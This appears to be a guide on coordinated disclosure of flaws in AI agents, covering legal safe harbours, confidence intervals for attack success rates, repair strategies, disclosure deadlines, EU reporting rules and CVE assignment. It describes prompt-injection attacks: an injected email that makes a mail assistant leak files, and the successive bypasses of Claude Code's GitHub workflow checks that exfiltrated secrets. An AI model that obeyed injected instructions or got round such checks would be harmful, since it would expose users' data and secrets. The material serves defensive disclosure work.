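Anthropic promises not to pursue legal action over research if the researcher makes a good-faith effort to follow its policy. Researchers must report flaws without conditions, so they cannot ask for money before revealing a flaw or threaten to publish irresponsibly. They must also obey all applicable laws and must not be on a sanctions list or live in a country under US sanctions. Anthropic generally presumes that people who follow its guidelines are acting in good faith, but it reserves the final decision for itself. If it changes the policy, the old terms still apply to flaws that researchers have already disclosed.

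HackerOne, by contrast, argues that a company shouldn't withdraw protection retroactively or decide alone whether research was in good faith. If the two sides disagree about good faith, it says they should look to accepted practice. HackerOne's version is better for researchers, because under Anthropic's wording the company that might sue also judges whether its promise applies. A vendor could reply that it can't give an outsider the final say on what happens to its customers' data. Under either wording, a researcher has a much stronger position if they keep a log of every trial and ask about doubtful cases in advance.

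GitHub makes a broader promise not to bring civil or criminal action, or notify law enforcement, over accidental or good-faith violations of its bounty policy. It also grants a limited exemption from its site rules. If a flaw may affect another company, GitHub notifies the researcher and gets that company's commitment not to sue the researcher before passing on even the non-identifying parts of the report. It shares the researcher's name and contact details only with their written permission.

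That protection is particularly useful for agents, whose parts often belong to different companies. A safe harbour from the harness vendor doesn't bind the companies that run the model or the mail service.

For years, most safe harbours covered security flaws, so people testing AI systems for harmful output might not be protected. In 2022, the US Justice Department announced that it would no longer seek charges over good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law, according to CyberScoop, but AI safety research fitted less clearly into this policy. Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, found no major developer of foundation models that offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators, and concluded that the companies' policies often discouraged outside evaluation.

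HackerOne introduced a standard text to fill this gap in January 2026. A company that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* makes three commitments:

1. It exempts good-faith AI research from terms of service that would get in the way.
2. It will not sue or report the researcher, even for bypassing technical protections on the system.
3. If someone else sues, it will take steps to make known that the research was in good faith, if the researcher asks.

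The definition covers testing for "a potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", which is broad enough to include a jailbreak in the researcher's own session. It may not cover withholding findings until someone pays, extracting sensitive data, or copying the model to build a competitor. The text applies only to systems that the adopting company owns or controls, so it doesn't cover parts of an agent that belong to other companies.

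A finder can't assume that a programme on HackerOne has adopted this text. HackerOne switches on its older safe harbour for security research by default in new programmes, but each company must opt in to the AI version. Companies that opt in get a badge on their programme page. Adoption doesn't change which findings a company accepts or pays for, so a jailbreak can have legal protection and still be out of scope.

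### What 20 trials can show

The 13 successes in 20 trials give an observed success rate of 65%, but another 20 trials would probably give a different figure. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, using a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. Wilson's method works well for small samples. With p for the observed rate, n for the number of trials and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the two ends of the range are:

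(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.65 and n = 20, this comes to (0.746 ± 0.230) / 1.192, or about 43% to 82%. The range includes 50%, the success rate OpenAI requires for its Safety Bug Bounty, so the true rate may be below that requirement. If the finder got 39 successes in 60 trials, also 65%, the range would narrow to about 52% to 76%.

The calculation assumes that every trial has the same chance of success and that one trial doesn't affect the next. An assistant with a memory can carry something over from an earlier attempt, so each trial should start in a fresh session. The finder should also fix the number of trials in advance and count all of them. Someone who tries thirty wordings and reports the best result will overstate that wording's success rate, because part of the result was luck. To avoid this, the finder should choose the wording first and then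 run 20 new trials with it.

Now suppose the vendor announces a fix, and the finder sends the same email 20 more times without success. The fix almost certainly had some effect, because if it had none, all 13 successes would fall in the first 20 attempts by chance only about six times in a million.

Even if the attack fails 20 times in a row after the fix, it may still work occasionally. If its success rate is now p, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − p)²⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 14%, so 20 clean trials rule out only rates above about 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit below 1% would take 299 clean trials, since 0.99 to the power of 299 is just under 0.05. Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives a quick estimate of the limit.

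The vendor is usually better placed to run 299 trials. Anthropic's rules, for example, exclude tools that generate substantial traffic, so a finder who wants to automate a long series of trials should ask the vendor first.

Neither the 14% nor the 1% is an upper limit on an attacker's success rate, because both describe one email, sent in one way to one version of the product. An attacker can test different wordings on a private account and send out only the one that works. If the fix blocks the original email completely but one rewording in 200 still succeeds 80% of the time, the finder won't discover that rewording by resending the original, whether 299 times or 299,000 times.

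Testing many wordings of an attack is better than testing one, but it still doesn't put an upper limit on the attacker's success, because an attacker can search for wordings that the tester didn't think of.

### Reproducing the attack

The vendor's first task is to tell the finder that the report has arrived. Anthropic promises to do this within three business days, and then to evaluate the finding, confirm any vulnerability with the finder and try to keep them informed. Without an acknowledgement, the finder can't tell whether anyone has read the report, though sending one doesn't commit the vendor to anything about the flaw.

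Staff then try the attack under the reported settings, using the stated success rate to decide how long to keep trying. If the true rate is 43%, the low end of the finder's range, six failures in a row would happen only about 3% of the time. After six failures, staff should suspect that their test differs from the finder's, perhaps in the model version or an approval setting, and ask the finder. If the report gives no rate, it is much harder to decide when to stop. An attack that succeeds one time in ten needs 29 trials for a 95% chance of at least one success.

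False reports about agents take unusually long to rule out. If someone invents a report about a conventional program, carefully following the steps will usually expose it. With an agent, a failed attempt proves little, so an honest vendor may run dozens of trials of an attack that never existed. Language models can write such reports in minutes, with plausible steps and consequences.

Anthropic requires finders to validate every flaw and include a working proof of concept. It may close false or purely theoretical reports from automated scanners or AI as "Not Applicable", and it refuses rewards for reports that lack the detail to reproduce the problem. This makes more work for honest finders, since someone who notices a missing check in the harness's source code must build an attack before Anthropic will consider a reward. That still seems fair, because the finder needs to validate only one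 report while the vendor may receive hundreds. The rule doesn't stop finders from using AI to search for flaws or draft the text, provided they have confirmed the result.

Duplicate reports add to the workload. Security researchers told Longpre and colleagues that reports with slightly different prompts or outputs could flood a reporting system, and suggested software that compares their meaning instead of looking for exact matches. Such software would need to be used carefully with agents, because two emails with nearly the same wording may get data out by different routes, and two that look unrelated may use the same one. Comparing the routes is more useful for deciding what to repair.

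### Blocking an input or removing a path

Once staff have reproduced the leak, they can add a filter that recognises the email or train the model to resist it. They can also limit what the assistant can do, for example by giving it access to only one folder, preventing it from sending mail while it summarises, or making it ask the user before writing to a new address.

A filter is quick to release and most users never notice it, so it is a sensible emergency measure, especially if attackers are already using the flaw. Removing a permission protects better against reworded attacks, but users lose a feature or have to click through more prompts, and some customers may have built their work around the old behaviour. Frequent prompts also weaken security, because people who see many of them tend to approve without reading.

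A removed permission is also much easier to test. Staff can bypass the model and send the harness a tool call asking to mail the file to a stranger. If the harness is supposed to refuse every such call, this is an ordinary software test, and the vendor doesn't need 299 test emails to be confident in the result. The vendor still has to check every remaining tool that could send data out.

A vendor can reasonably block the known attack at once, remove the permission or data path afterwards, and keep the report open until both are done. The finder can help by asking which kind of repair the vendor has made. A filter should be retested with new wordings of the attack, and a removed permission by looking for other ways to reach the same data.

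### Repeated repairs to Claude Code's GitHub workflow

A series of findings in 2026 shows what can happen when a vendor closes one attack route at a time. Anyone can open an "issue" on a public GitHub project, usually to report a bug. Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action runs the company's coding agent automatically on such projects to sort issues and review proposed changes. The workflow holds secrets, including keys to GitHub and to Anthropic's service. A stranger's text can therefore reach an agent that has access to those keys, and nobody approves each step the agent takes.

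Elad Meged, a founding engineer at Novee Security, tested this workflow on Anthropic's own project with the default settings. He did the same with Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex. Witts (2026) points out in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that the vendors couldn't blame a careless user, because they had chosen the configurations themselves. Novee disclosed the findings in late July, and Meged presented the full attacks at the Black Hat conference in August.

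Witts describes three flaws that Meged found in the Claude Code workflow, the second and third after Anthropic had patched the one before. Anthropic had 23 checks to catch dangerous commands, but they let through an option that looked like harmless text, and the program that received it ran it. Anthropic then removed the agent's access to the command shell. Meged got secrets out through read commands that the harness approved automatically. After another patch, he used a website that the harness trusted in advance and passed the secret out through public download counts.

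Meged told Help Net Security, in *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, that each patch changed what counted as safe and so showed his team where to look next. By the last round, the attack made no connection to any server of his and left no logs. Removing shell access was a substantial change and much better than blocking a phrase, but it didn't end the problem because the agent could still read both the stranger's text and the secrets, and still had some way to send information out.

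Anthropic paid a bounty in every round. Meged thinks it was right to pay and says the company treated his team well. He also says "their fixes weren't inadequate or lazy", since each patch closed the hole he had reported. But he objects that paying a bounty for each bypass treats every finding as a separate bug. When one researcher keeps breaking the same part of the design in different ways, he argues, each payment signals that the matter is closed although users are still exposed.

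Under Anthropic's May 2026 policy, several vulnerabilities with one underlying cause earn a single bounty. Whether Meged's findings had one cause depends on how broadly the cause is described. They involved different checks and different pieces of code, which supports separate payments. But they also shared a pattern, which Meged describes as the harness marking something as safe early on and later components relying on that label without checking again.

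Vendors have a good reason to keep paying for bypasses that share a cause. If Anthropic had refused Meged a second bounty because he had already reported the cause, he would have had less reason to keep testing, and the later routes might have stayed open to attackers. Anthropic's planned broad repair for attacks that bypass Claude Code's approval prompt carries a similar risk, since finders may stop looking if they expect the company to close their reports as duplicates. Vendors could avoid both problems by paying for each working bypass while recording the shared cause separately and making someone responsible for removing it. Paying more for reports that identify the shared cause would also help. Nobody has tested whether these changes would produce better repairs.

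Meged's account has limits as evidence. He builds agents for automated security testing and benefits from attention to these flaws, and the public description of the successive rounds comes mainly from him. But several others found flaws in the same workflow independently:

- RyotaK, of GMO Flatt Security, reported a way to take over projects that used it in January. Anthropic fixed the central flaw within four days and strengthened the workflow further through the spring, according to The Hacker News (2026), with the fixes in version 1.0.94.
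- Tenable (2026) reported in February that an outsider's configuration file could run commands there, which Anthropic fixed in version 1.0.78.
- Microsoft (2026) found that the workflow could expose secrets when it processed untrusted content from GitHub.
- Sood's report concerns version 1.0.185, in which a permission check and a filter on comments relied on different events.

These flaws differ too much to prove that they share a single cause, but they make it unwise to treat the latest patch as proof that the workflow was safe.

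Google and OpenAI responded with broader changes. Google rated its flaw 10 out of 10 for severity and changed which inputs Gemini CLI trusts when it runs unattended. According to Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, that change was big enough to break existing set-ups. OpenAI had run two stages of its workflow in one shared workspace, so an attacker could leave instructions in the first stage that the second, more privileged stage would follow. It split the stages into isolated jobs. Both repairs resemble what Meged calls a structural fix, in which the harness rechecks whether something is safe just before it is used.

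Such repairs should last longer, since they don't depend on the attacker's exact route, but the evidence for this is still limited. Meged described several rounds of testing against Anthropic's patches but nothing comparable against the redesigned Google and OpenAI workflows, so the lack of new bypasses there may only reflect less testing. OpenAI's repair also protected its own project first. According to Underhill, the researchers warned that other organisations with similar multi-stage workflows may still be vulnerable, and those organisations have to change their own configurations.

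## Setting the disclosure date

A repair can take several rounds, as Anthropic's did, and the finder has to decide how long to stay silent. A disclosure deadline is the date on which the finder will publish even if the vendor has not finished. It limits how long the embargo lasts and gives the vendor a reason to start work.

Some finders take the date from a published policy, while others agree on one with the vendor or let a coordinator set it. In each case, the date belongs in the first report so that the vendor can plan around it. Anthropic's safe harbour requires researchers to report without conditions, so a report to Anthropic should describe the date as a publication plan, without attaching any demand to it.

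Finders usually extend a deadline when the vendor has almost finished the fix or the fix is unusually hard. They shorten it when attackers are already using the flaw or someone else has published it, because staying silent then mostly keeps users from protecting themselves.

### Two policy changes in November 2026

Ninety days was a common deadline until 2026. Since 2021, Project Zero, a Google team that searches widely used software for security flaws, had given vendors up to 90 days to fix a flaw, plus 30 days for users to install the fix. Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* on 13 November that the team would publish 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not a fix exists. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

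Anthropic published *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) three days later. It covers flaws that Anthropic uses its Claude models to find in other people's software. For reports made on or after 1 January 2027, the deadline drops from 90 days to 30 for flaws of critical or high severity, and to 45 for the rest. The full rules are in Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*.

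| | Project Zero | Anthropic, from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical and high severity | 90 days, then 60, then 30 | 30 days |
| Lower severity | The same | 45 days |
| Extension | Rare exceptions, such as the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown | 14 days on request if the vendor is making progress; more for exceptionally complex repairs |
| Attackers already using the flaw | A separate Google policy applies | 7 days, with a possible 7 more |
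| Details already public | May publish at once | May publish technical details sooner |

Project Zero will also publish early if the vendor asks. Anthropic promises to work out a separate timetable for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to an internet standard.

Both policies govern flaws that these teams report to others, so they set no date for someone who finds a flaw in Claude Code or Gemini. Anthropic says its older *Responsible Disclosure Policy* generally governs reports from outsiders. Someone who discovers that an injected email can leak files through an Anthropic product therefore can't hold the company to 30 days under the new rules. But they can fairly point out that Anthropic considers 30 days a suitable deadline for other vendors' serious flaws.

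The Anthropic policy also has a gap, because it doesn't cover flaws that AI has found and no human has reviewed, including those from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects. Zorz (2026) notes in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that the company did not say which deadline applies to those findings.

Some open-source projects had moved earlier. GNOME (2026), which makes a desktop for Linux, adopted a 30-day deadline for issues reported on or after 1 August. CPANSec (2026), the security group for Perl's public code archive, chose a 14-day default, which maintainers can ask to extend. According to GNOME, the Linux kernel project immediately publishes reports that seem to be AI-generated because it assumes attackers with similar tools already know about the flaw. GNOME rejected that approach as extreme and unkind to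 maintainers.

### The argument for less time

The case for shorter deadlines depends on the claim that, because of AI, other people find the same flaw sooner, attackers exploit it sooner, and vendors can repair it sooner.

Rediscovery matters because an embargo protects users only while attackers don't know about the flaw. As an invented example, suppose the chance that somebody else finds a particular flaw is 2% in any 30 days. Over 90 days the chance is about 6% (1 − 0.98³), so a long embargo adds little risk. If AI tools raise the monthly chance to 30%, the 90-day figure is about 66% (1 − 0.7³), and somebody else will probably find the flaw during the embargo. Anthropic reports seeing more rediscovery as models improve, and Silvanovich also believes the risk has risen. Both teams find and report many flaws, so they are well placed to notice a change, but neither post includes a measured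 rate. A published count of how often two finders reported the same flaw, and how far apart in time, would make the claim much easier to assess.

The claim about exploitation mostly concerns what happens after a patch. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program and work out the flaw from what changed. Silvanovich argues that language models have made this so quick that defenders should assume no delay between patch and attack, which she calls a "reasonable, though imperfect" model. Project Zero therefore dropped its extra 30 days, while Anthropic still generally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in November 2026 Google's threat researchers found an exposed server hosting a tool built to research vulnerabilities and turn them into attacks. This is evidence that someone is building such tools, but not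 of how well they work.

Faster exploitation also makes publishing a vulnerability without a patch more dangerous. If attackers can quickly reconstruct a flaw from a patch, they can use a written explanation at least as quickly. So the argument for a short deadline depends heavily on whether vendors will finish the patch in time.

Anthropic notes that models can now help write patches, and it includes a suggested patch with its reports where it can. Silvanovich gives the most direct evidence of how quickly bugs can be fixed. In a post on X quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, she wrote that volunteer projects had fixed all but one of the bugs Project Zero reported to them in 2026 in under 30 days, and that the other took 31. However, Project Zero's reports are unusually thorough, and she gave no equivalent figure for companies.

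### Which flaws a shorter deadline affects

Shortening the disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 makes little difference for flaws that the vendor would have fixed within 30 days anyway. For flaws that the vendor would not have fixed even in 90 days, users are warned two months sooner. The danger is in flaws that the vendor would have fixed between day 31 and day 90. Unless the shorter deadline makes the vendor fix these sooner, attackers receive details of an open flaw that they would otherwise have had to find themselves.

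Whether the change helps therefore depends on how many flaws would be fixed between those dates. GNOME seems to have few such flaws, so it loses little by publishing on day 30. Its security coordinator, Michael Catanzaro, found that maintainers typically fix a flaw within one to three weeks or not at all before day 90, according to Linuxiac's *GNOME Cuts Security Disclosure Deadline From 90 to 30 Days*. GNOME adds that publication sometimes helps, because contributors who don't regularly maintain the code may try to fix a flaw once it has a CVE identifier.

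A company that must test a change on many supported versions, or wait for a hardware partner, probably has many more repairs that take two months. The vendors that Project Zero consulted worried about such delays and warned that switching immediately to a shorter period could expose unfixed flaws to attackers while companies were still improving their repair processes. Project Zero agreed and chose to shorten the period in steps.

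The vendors also warned that fixed deadlines can distort priorities. If Project Zero reports a moderate flaw with a deadline and a customer reports a worse one without a deadline, engineers will be tempted to fix the moderate flaw first because missing its deadline would be public. Vendors also told Project Zero that a company that can't meet a deadline may stop trying. Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys told ITPro that the concern about priorities was fair, "but the alternative was letting attackers set the deadline". His reply is persuasive for flaws that attackers are likely to find, but it doesn't address the delay in fixing the customer's more serious flaw.

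The security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicts that maintainers will "burn out and give up". According to an analysis by the company VulnCheck, cited by ITPro, 100,000 vulnerabilities had been discovered in 2026 by November, more than double the total for all of 2025. Reports have also become longer. *Respecting maintainer time should be in security policies* describes AI-written reports the length of a blog post, which take more of a maintainer's time whether or not the flaw is real. A disclosure deadline can change which work volunteer maintainers do first, but it doesn't give them more time to do it.

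When someone reports a single flaw in an agent, the overload argument is stronger for two volunteers who maintain a mail connector than for a large vendor that sells an assistant, because the vendor can assign more staff. CPANSec calls immediate publication unfair to such volunteers, but also calls it unfair to keep users waiting for a warning. A reasonable compromise is to set a short default deadline and extend it for maintainers who reply and can describe their progress.

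### What Anthropic's dashboard can show

Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. By 2 November 2026, it had reported 5,087 of them to 680 projects. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 reports, and Anthropic knew of patches for 629.

The repair rate of about 12% (629 of 5,087) does not show whether maintainers can meet a 30-day deadline, because it mixes reports sent months earlier with others sent in the previous week. This low rate therefore does not necessarily contradict Silvanovich's figures. A better test would count how many reports at least 30 days old had a patch by day 30. Anthropic calls patches a lagging indicator.

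Outside security firms had reviewed only 1,862 of the 5,087 reports before Anthropic passed them on. The firms had checked 6,376 of the models' 37,966 candidate flaws and judged 94.2% of those they checked to be real. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 reports straight to maintainers without this review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings, and it warns that these may contain false positives. Even if all 629 known patches were for reviewed reports, only about a third of the reviewed reports would have been patched. The true share could be lower, since some patches may be for unreviewed reports, or higher, since Anthropic may not know about every patch. Some reports also describe real bugs that the maintainers don't intend to fix.

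The dashboard is good evidence that one company can find flaws much faster than people can check them, and Anthropic says human review limits how many it reports. Some projects are also slow. Anthropic's post mentions critical and high-severity reports that had passed the old 90-day deadline without publication, and Anthropic gave those maintainers another 30 days.

Anthropic counts real bugs that someone else had already reported among its confirmed findings, so the headline figures don't show how many were rediscoveries. The published entries also provide little information about AI agents, because they are mostly conventional code errors, such as writing past the end of a reserved area of memory.

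### Whether severity should change the date

Anthropic gives a serious flaw a shorter deadline than a minor one, but Project Zero gives both the same. Silvanovich argues that severity doesn't affect whether attackers will find a flaw, only how much harm they can do with it. Project Zero also reports only flaws of substantial severity, so it has fewer minor ones to treat differently.

Her point about discovery seems roughly right, although attackers presumably search hardest where the rewards are greatest. It doesn't settle the question, because the expected harm depends on the damage as well as the chance of discovery. A severe flaw does more damage if attackers find it during the embargo, but also if the finder publishes before a repair, so severity doesn't show which date is better.

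The best reason for Anthropic's approach is that a maintainer who receives ten reports on the same morning can tell from the dates which to repair first. This reduces the problem of distorted priorities, at least among Anthropic's own reports. The disadvantage is that people will argue about severity ratings. Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's view when they disagree, so a maintainer who wants 15 more days has a reason to rate a high-severity flaw as medium. Evidence that attackers are using the flaw overrides the rating.

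Arguments about severity would be frequent with agents, because vendors disagree about how serious an injected instruction is, or whether it is a vulnerability at all. A finder can avoid them by following Project Zero and using the same deadline for every finding. Sending many findings to one small project is a better reason to stagger deadlines than differences in severity are.

### A report made on 1 March 2027

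Counting the day of the report as day 0, the two policies give these dates:

| Date | Day | Under the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 8 March | 7 | Anthropic's target if attackers are already using the flaw |
| 16 March | 15 | Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator if nobody has replied |
| 31 March | 30 | Anthropic's deadline for critical and high severity |
| 14 April | 44 | The same deadline with a 14-day extension |
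| 15 April | 45 | Anthropic's deadline for all other flaws |
| 29 April | 59 | The same deadline with a 14-day extension |
| 30 April | 60 | Project Zero's deadline for every flaw |

A vendor that earns an extension on a serious flaw has almost as long to repair it as a vendor repairing a minor flaw without an extension. The deadline also depends on the report date. If Anthropic had reported the flaw on 31 December 2026, the old 90-day rule would have set the deadline at 31 March 2027, the same day as for a serious flaw reported two months later.

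If the vendor releases a patch on 20 March, Project Zero still discloses the vulnerability on 30 April unless the vendor asks for an earlier date. If the vendor expects to finish the patch on 4 May, the disclosure date stays the same, and the vendor has to protect its users another way for four days, such as by switching off the affected feature.

### When there is no complete fix

A deadline assumes that the vendor can do something before it arrives. When an agent obeys instructions injected through an email, no vendor can promise that the model will ignore every possible wording of them. Bieringer and colleagues consider it an open question how responsible disclosure should work for such weaknesses, since extra time doesn't help if no repair is possible.

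One proposal is for organisations to collect harmful inputs in "disclosure datasets" and release them in batches instead of one at a time. Developers can use each batch for the next round of training and testing. Periodic release also gives providers time to restrict access or add ordinary security measures around the model. This suits jailbreaks and rewordings, where one more example is useful mainly as test data. It works less well for a leak through a mail assistant, because users need to hear about that assistant without waiting for the batch to fill up. A batch also gives attackers a collection of working inputs if developers haven't used the time to protect their systems.

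For a specific leak, the finder can set a deadline for fixing the harness, the software around the model. By that date, the vendor should have closed the route the data took or told users which feature to switch off. Models' tendency to follow injected text is already public, so there is no reason to delay publication until someone fixes it.

Project Zero's new approach helps because the disclosure date no longer depends on whether a flaw counts as fixed. Silvanovich explains that the team often had to contact a vendor several times to agree on whether a flaw was fixed, especially in code that the vendor doesn't ship to users, and that it expects more disputes as vendors try remedies other than patches. With agents, the dispute could continue indefinitely, since a filter that blocks 99 out of 100 wordings of an attack is only a partial fix. Under the new approach, the finder can publish what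 the vendor has done and what still works without first settling that dispute. The drawback is that a vendor making good-faith progress gets no extra time, so someone using this approach with a small project may want to keep Anthropic's 14-day extension.

### When the fix is on a server

Users of a hosted assistant usually have nothing to install, so the finder can publish soon after confirming the fix. The argument that patches reveal flaws is also much weaker for hosted products, because attackers can't compare old and new versions of code that stays on the vendor's servers.

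The finder can't inspect the vendor's new code, so it helps to ask the vendor whether the fix has reached every region and account type. If part of the agent runs on laptops, the publication date should give users time to update it.

The vendor of a hosted agent can often disable a feature temporarily, so the finder can fairly ask for a mitigation within days, even if they allow 30 or 45 days for a proper repair.

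### Several vendors, one flaw

Suppose the same attack email works on assistants from three companies. The finder reports it to one on 1 March and to another on 20 March, allowing each 30 days. The deadlines are 31 March and 19 April, so publishing on the first date would expose the second company's users 19 days before its deadline. The finder should either report to every company on the same day or set a single publication date that gives the last company told enough time.

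With a single disclosure date, the fastest vendor may have to keep quiet about a finished fix while it waits for the slowest. A leak also becomes more likely as more organisations are told. If each of 20 organisations independently had a 2% chance of leaking the flaw, the chance of at least one leak would be about 33% (1 − 0.98²⁰). It therefore makes sense to start with the vendors whose products the finder has tested or has good reason to think are affected, and to keep the embargo short when the group is large.

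An outside coordinator, such as CERT/CC, can take over much of this work, including looking for the right contacts, passing the report on, proposing a common date and trying to settle disagreements. Competing vendors may also share details more readily with a neutral party. But a coordinator usually can't force a company to fix anything. Under Anthropic's policy, if a maintainer hasn't replied after 15 days, Anthropic aims to contact a coordinator, but the original deadline still applies.

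Finding every affected vendor is harder when many products use one model. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) takes up Longpre and colleagues' idea for centres that route reports by tags. Meta, for example, could subscribe to reports tagged "Llama 3.3", one of its models, and a government agency to reports about cybersecurity. This would work well when finders know which model they tested, but they often don't. Anthropic treats a vulnerability pattern that affects many projects at once as a special case. It aims to notify the affected parties and give every maintainer the information they need before it publishes, but its policy sets no number of days for this.

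Vultron, a protocol that CERT/CC proposed in 2022, is meant to make such cases manageable when there are too many participants for one person to coordinate by email. Each participant tracks its own progress on the report, from receiving and checking it to accepting, deferring or closing it. The participants also track the embargo, which one of them may propose and the others may accept or ask to revise. Finally, they record whether the vendor knows about the flaw, whether a fix is ready and in use, whether the public knows, whether attack code is public, and whether anyone has seen attacks. When something changes, a participant sends the others a standard message that their software can process.

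If the three companies used Vultron, the finder could propose 31 March, and the slowest company could accept it for now and then ask for a later date, so they would have an agreed date while they negotiated. If someone published the email on 12 March, the embargo would end for all of them. The protocol relies on participants to send honest messages. It also records a fix only as ready or not ready, which suits a change in a harness much better than training that makes a model somewhat harder to fool.

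Bieringer and colleagues propose a permanent, independent body that would receive reports of weaknesses, vulnerabilities and incidents in AI systems. Most reports would be machine-readable, because they expect far more than staff could read. The body would publish sensitive information only in aggregate or not at all, and control researchers' access to the rest. If a company wanted to keep its commercial model secret, someone could demonstrate the same weakness on a substitute, and the body would certify, without naming the company, that the substitute behaved like the original.

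They prefer independence from both governments and insurers. As a warning, they cite MITRE, which manages the CVE list and said in April 2025 that its US government funding was running out. They suggest regular audits to help the body earn trust. Such a body could help a finder whose report concerns a dozen companies, and its records might eventually supply the missing figures on rediscovery. But it would attract attackers, as a central FLARE-AI store would, and a body independent of governments and industry would still need funding. The proposal doesn't list setting publication dates among the body's tasks, so finders would still need to set their own deadlines.

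### Legal deadlines in the European Union

Vendors may also have to meet legal deadlines that are separate from the finder's. The reporting duties in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act have applied since 11 September 2026, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened the reporting website the same day (Help Net Security, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, 2026). The law's broader security requirements take effect on 11 December 2027. Open-source software stewards, the organisations that support such projects on a sustained basis, must also report from that date.

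Manufacturers must report a vulnerability in their product when there is reliable evidence that attackers are exploiting it. They must also report severe incidents that affect the product's security. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the deadlines:

- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware;
- a fuller notification with an initial assessment within 72 hours of becoming aware;
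- a final report within 14 days of a corrective measure becoming available or, for a severe incident, within one month of the 72-hour notification.

Suppose a vendor learns at 09:00 on 10 March 2027 that criminals are using the injected email to steal files, and releases a fix on 20 March. Its early warning is due by 09:00 on 11 March, the fuller notification by 09:00 on 13 March, and the final report by 3 April. According to Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report*, European Commission guidance says a manufacturer becomes aware once it is reasonably certain after an initial assessment, which it must carry out as soon as possible. A vendor therefore can't postpone the deadlines by leaving a report unread for a fortnight.

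Most reports from researchers don't trigger these duties. A demonstration on the finder's own test account isn't malicious exploitation, and Mondaq's *Preparing For The EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that flaws found through good-faith research are generally exempt from mandatory reporting. The Act applies to "products with digital elements", including software that connects to a device or network. It also applies to products that were on the market before the duties began. A company whose agent is only a hosted service should check whether the Act covers it.

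The manufacturer's report goes to ENISA and to a national incident response team, which shares it with its counterparts in other countries where the product is available. The team can delay sharing it in exceptional circumstances. The report isn't public, but Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers* lists a separate duty to inform affected users and, where appropriate, all users. If a finder sees signs that someone is already using the flaw, the vendor needs that evidence immediately, because it may start the 24-hour period and is a good reason to publish earlier.

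## Getting a CVE record and warning users

Users of an agent usually learn about a repaired flaw from the vendor's advisory or from a record in the CVE list. Many companies use vulnerability scanners, which compare their installed software with the CVE list and report any match, instead of reading each advisory. A flaw without a CVE record produces no match, so these companies may never hear of it.

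### Requesting an identifier

Each CNA has a scope, such as its own products. All CNAs work under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules Version 4.2.0* (2026), which took effect on 25 August. The CNA whose scope best fits the flaw, often the product's vendor, gets the first opportunity to assign an identifier, according to the 2024 version of the rules quoted in Semgrep's *The CVE program’s new rules* (2024).

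For the mail assistant that leaks files, the request would go like this:

1. The finder searches the CVE list for the same flaw and asks the vendor whether anyone has already requested an identifier.
2. The finder checks whether the vendor is on the CVE Program's public list of CNAs. If it isn't, its security policy may name the CNA it uses.
3. The finder asks that CNA for an identifier, preferably in the first private report.
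4. The CNA decides whether the behaviour is a vulnerability and, if so, reserves a number.
5. When the flaw becomes public, the CNA publishes the record with a description, the affected versions and a link. NVD, the US National Vulnerability Database, lists a public web page about the flaw among the requirements.

It helps to request a CVE identifier early. Eylam Milner, whose company Echo is a CNA, says in IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026) that some flaws get an identifier almost immediately while others wait weeks or months. A finder with a 30-day deadline may reach it without an identifier, but can still publish on time and add the identifier later. They should also ask the CNA to publish the record on the same day as the write-up, because scanners can't use a reserved identifier with an empty record.

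The finder should also say how many flaws the report contains. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026), the Program's governing board reaffirmed on 2 September that independently identifiable vulnerabilities should get separate identifiers. Some CNAs had begun to put several into one record as their workload grew. The board planned to replace "should" with "must" in the relevant rules, because vulnerability scanning and incident response depend on telling flaws apart. Ten wordings of the email that exploit the same missing check are probably one vulnerability, but if the mail assistant's harness sends files without confirmation and another company's connector opens folders the user never approved, those are probably two, each with its own set of affected versions.

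NVD used to add product names and severity scores to most records, but Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that it can no longer keep up. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in April 2026 NVD began prioritizing flaws that attackers are known to be using, software the US government uses and software it classes as critical. Other new records appear as "Not Scheduled", although anyone can email NVD to ask for the extra analysis. For many agents, users and their scanners may therefore get only the CNA's own text, so the finder should ask to see the affected versions before the CNA publishes them.

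### What counts, and how the rules treat hosted services

A CNA may not refuse an identifier solely because the flaw is in an AI system or a cloud service. Three CVE board members discussed this principle of technology-neutral assignment in *Expected Impact of the CNA Rules 4.0*, a We Speak CVE podcast about the 2024 rules. The CNA still has to judge whether a particular prompt injection is a vulnerability. If the CNA is a vendor that rejected the original report because it regards injected instructions as expected behaviour, it can refuse the identifier for the same reason.

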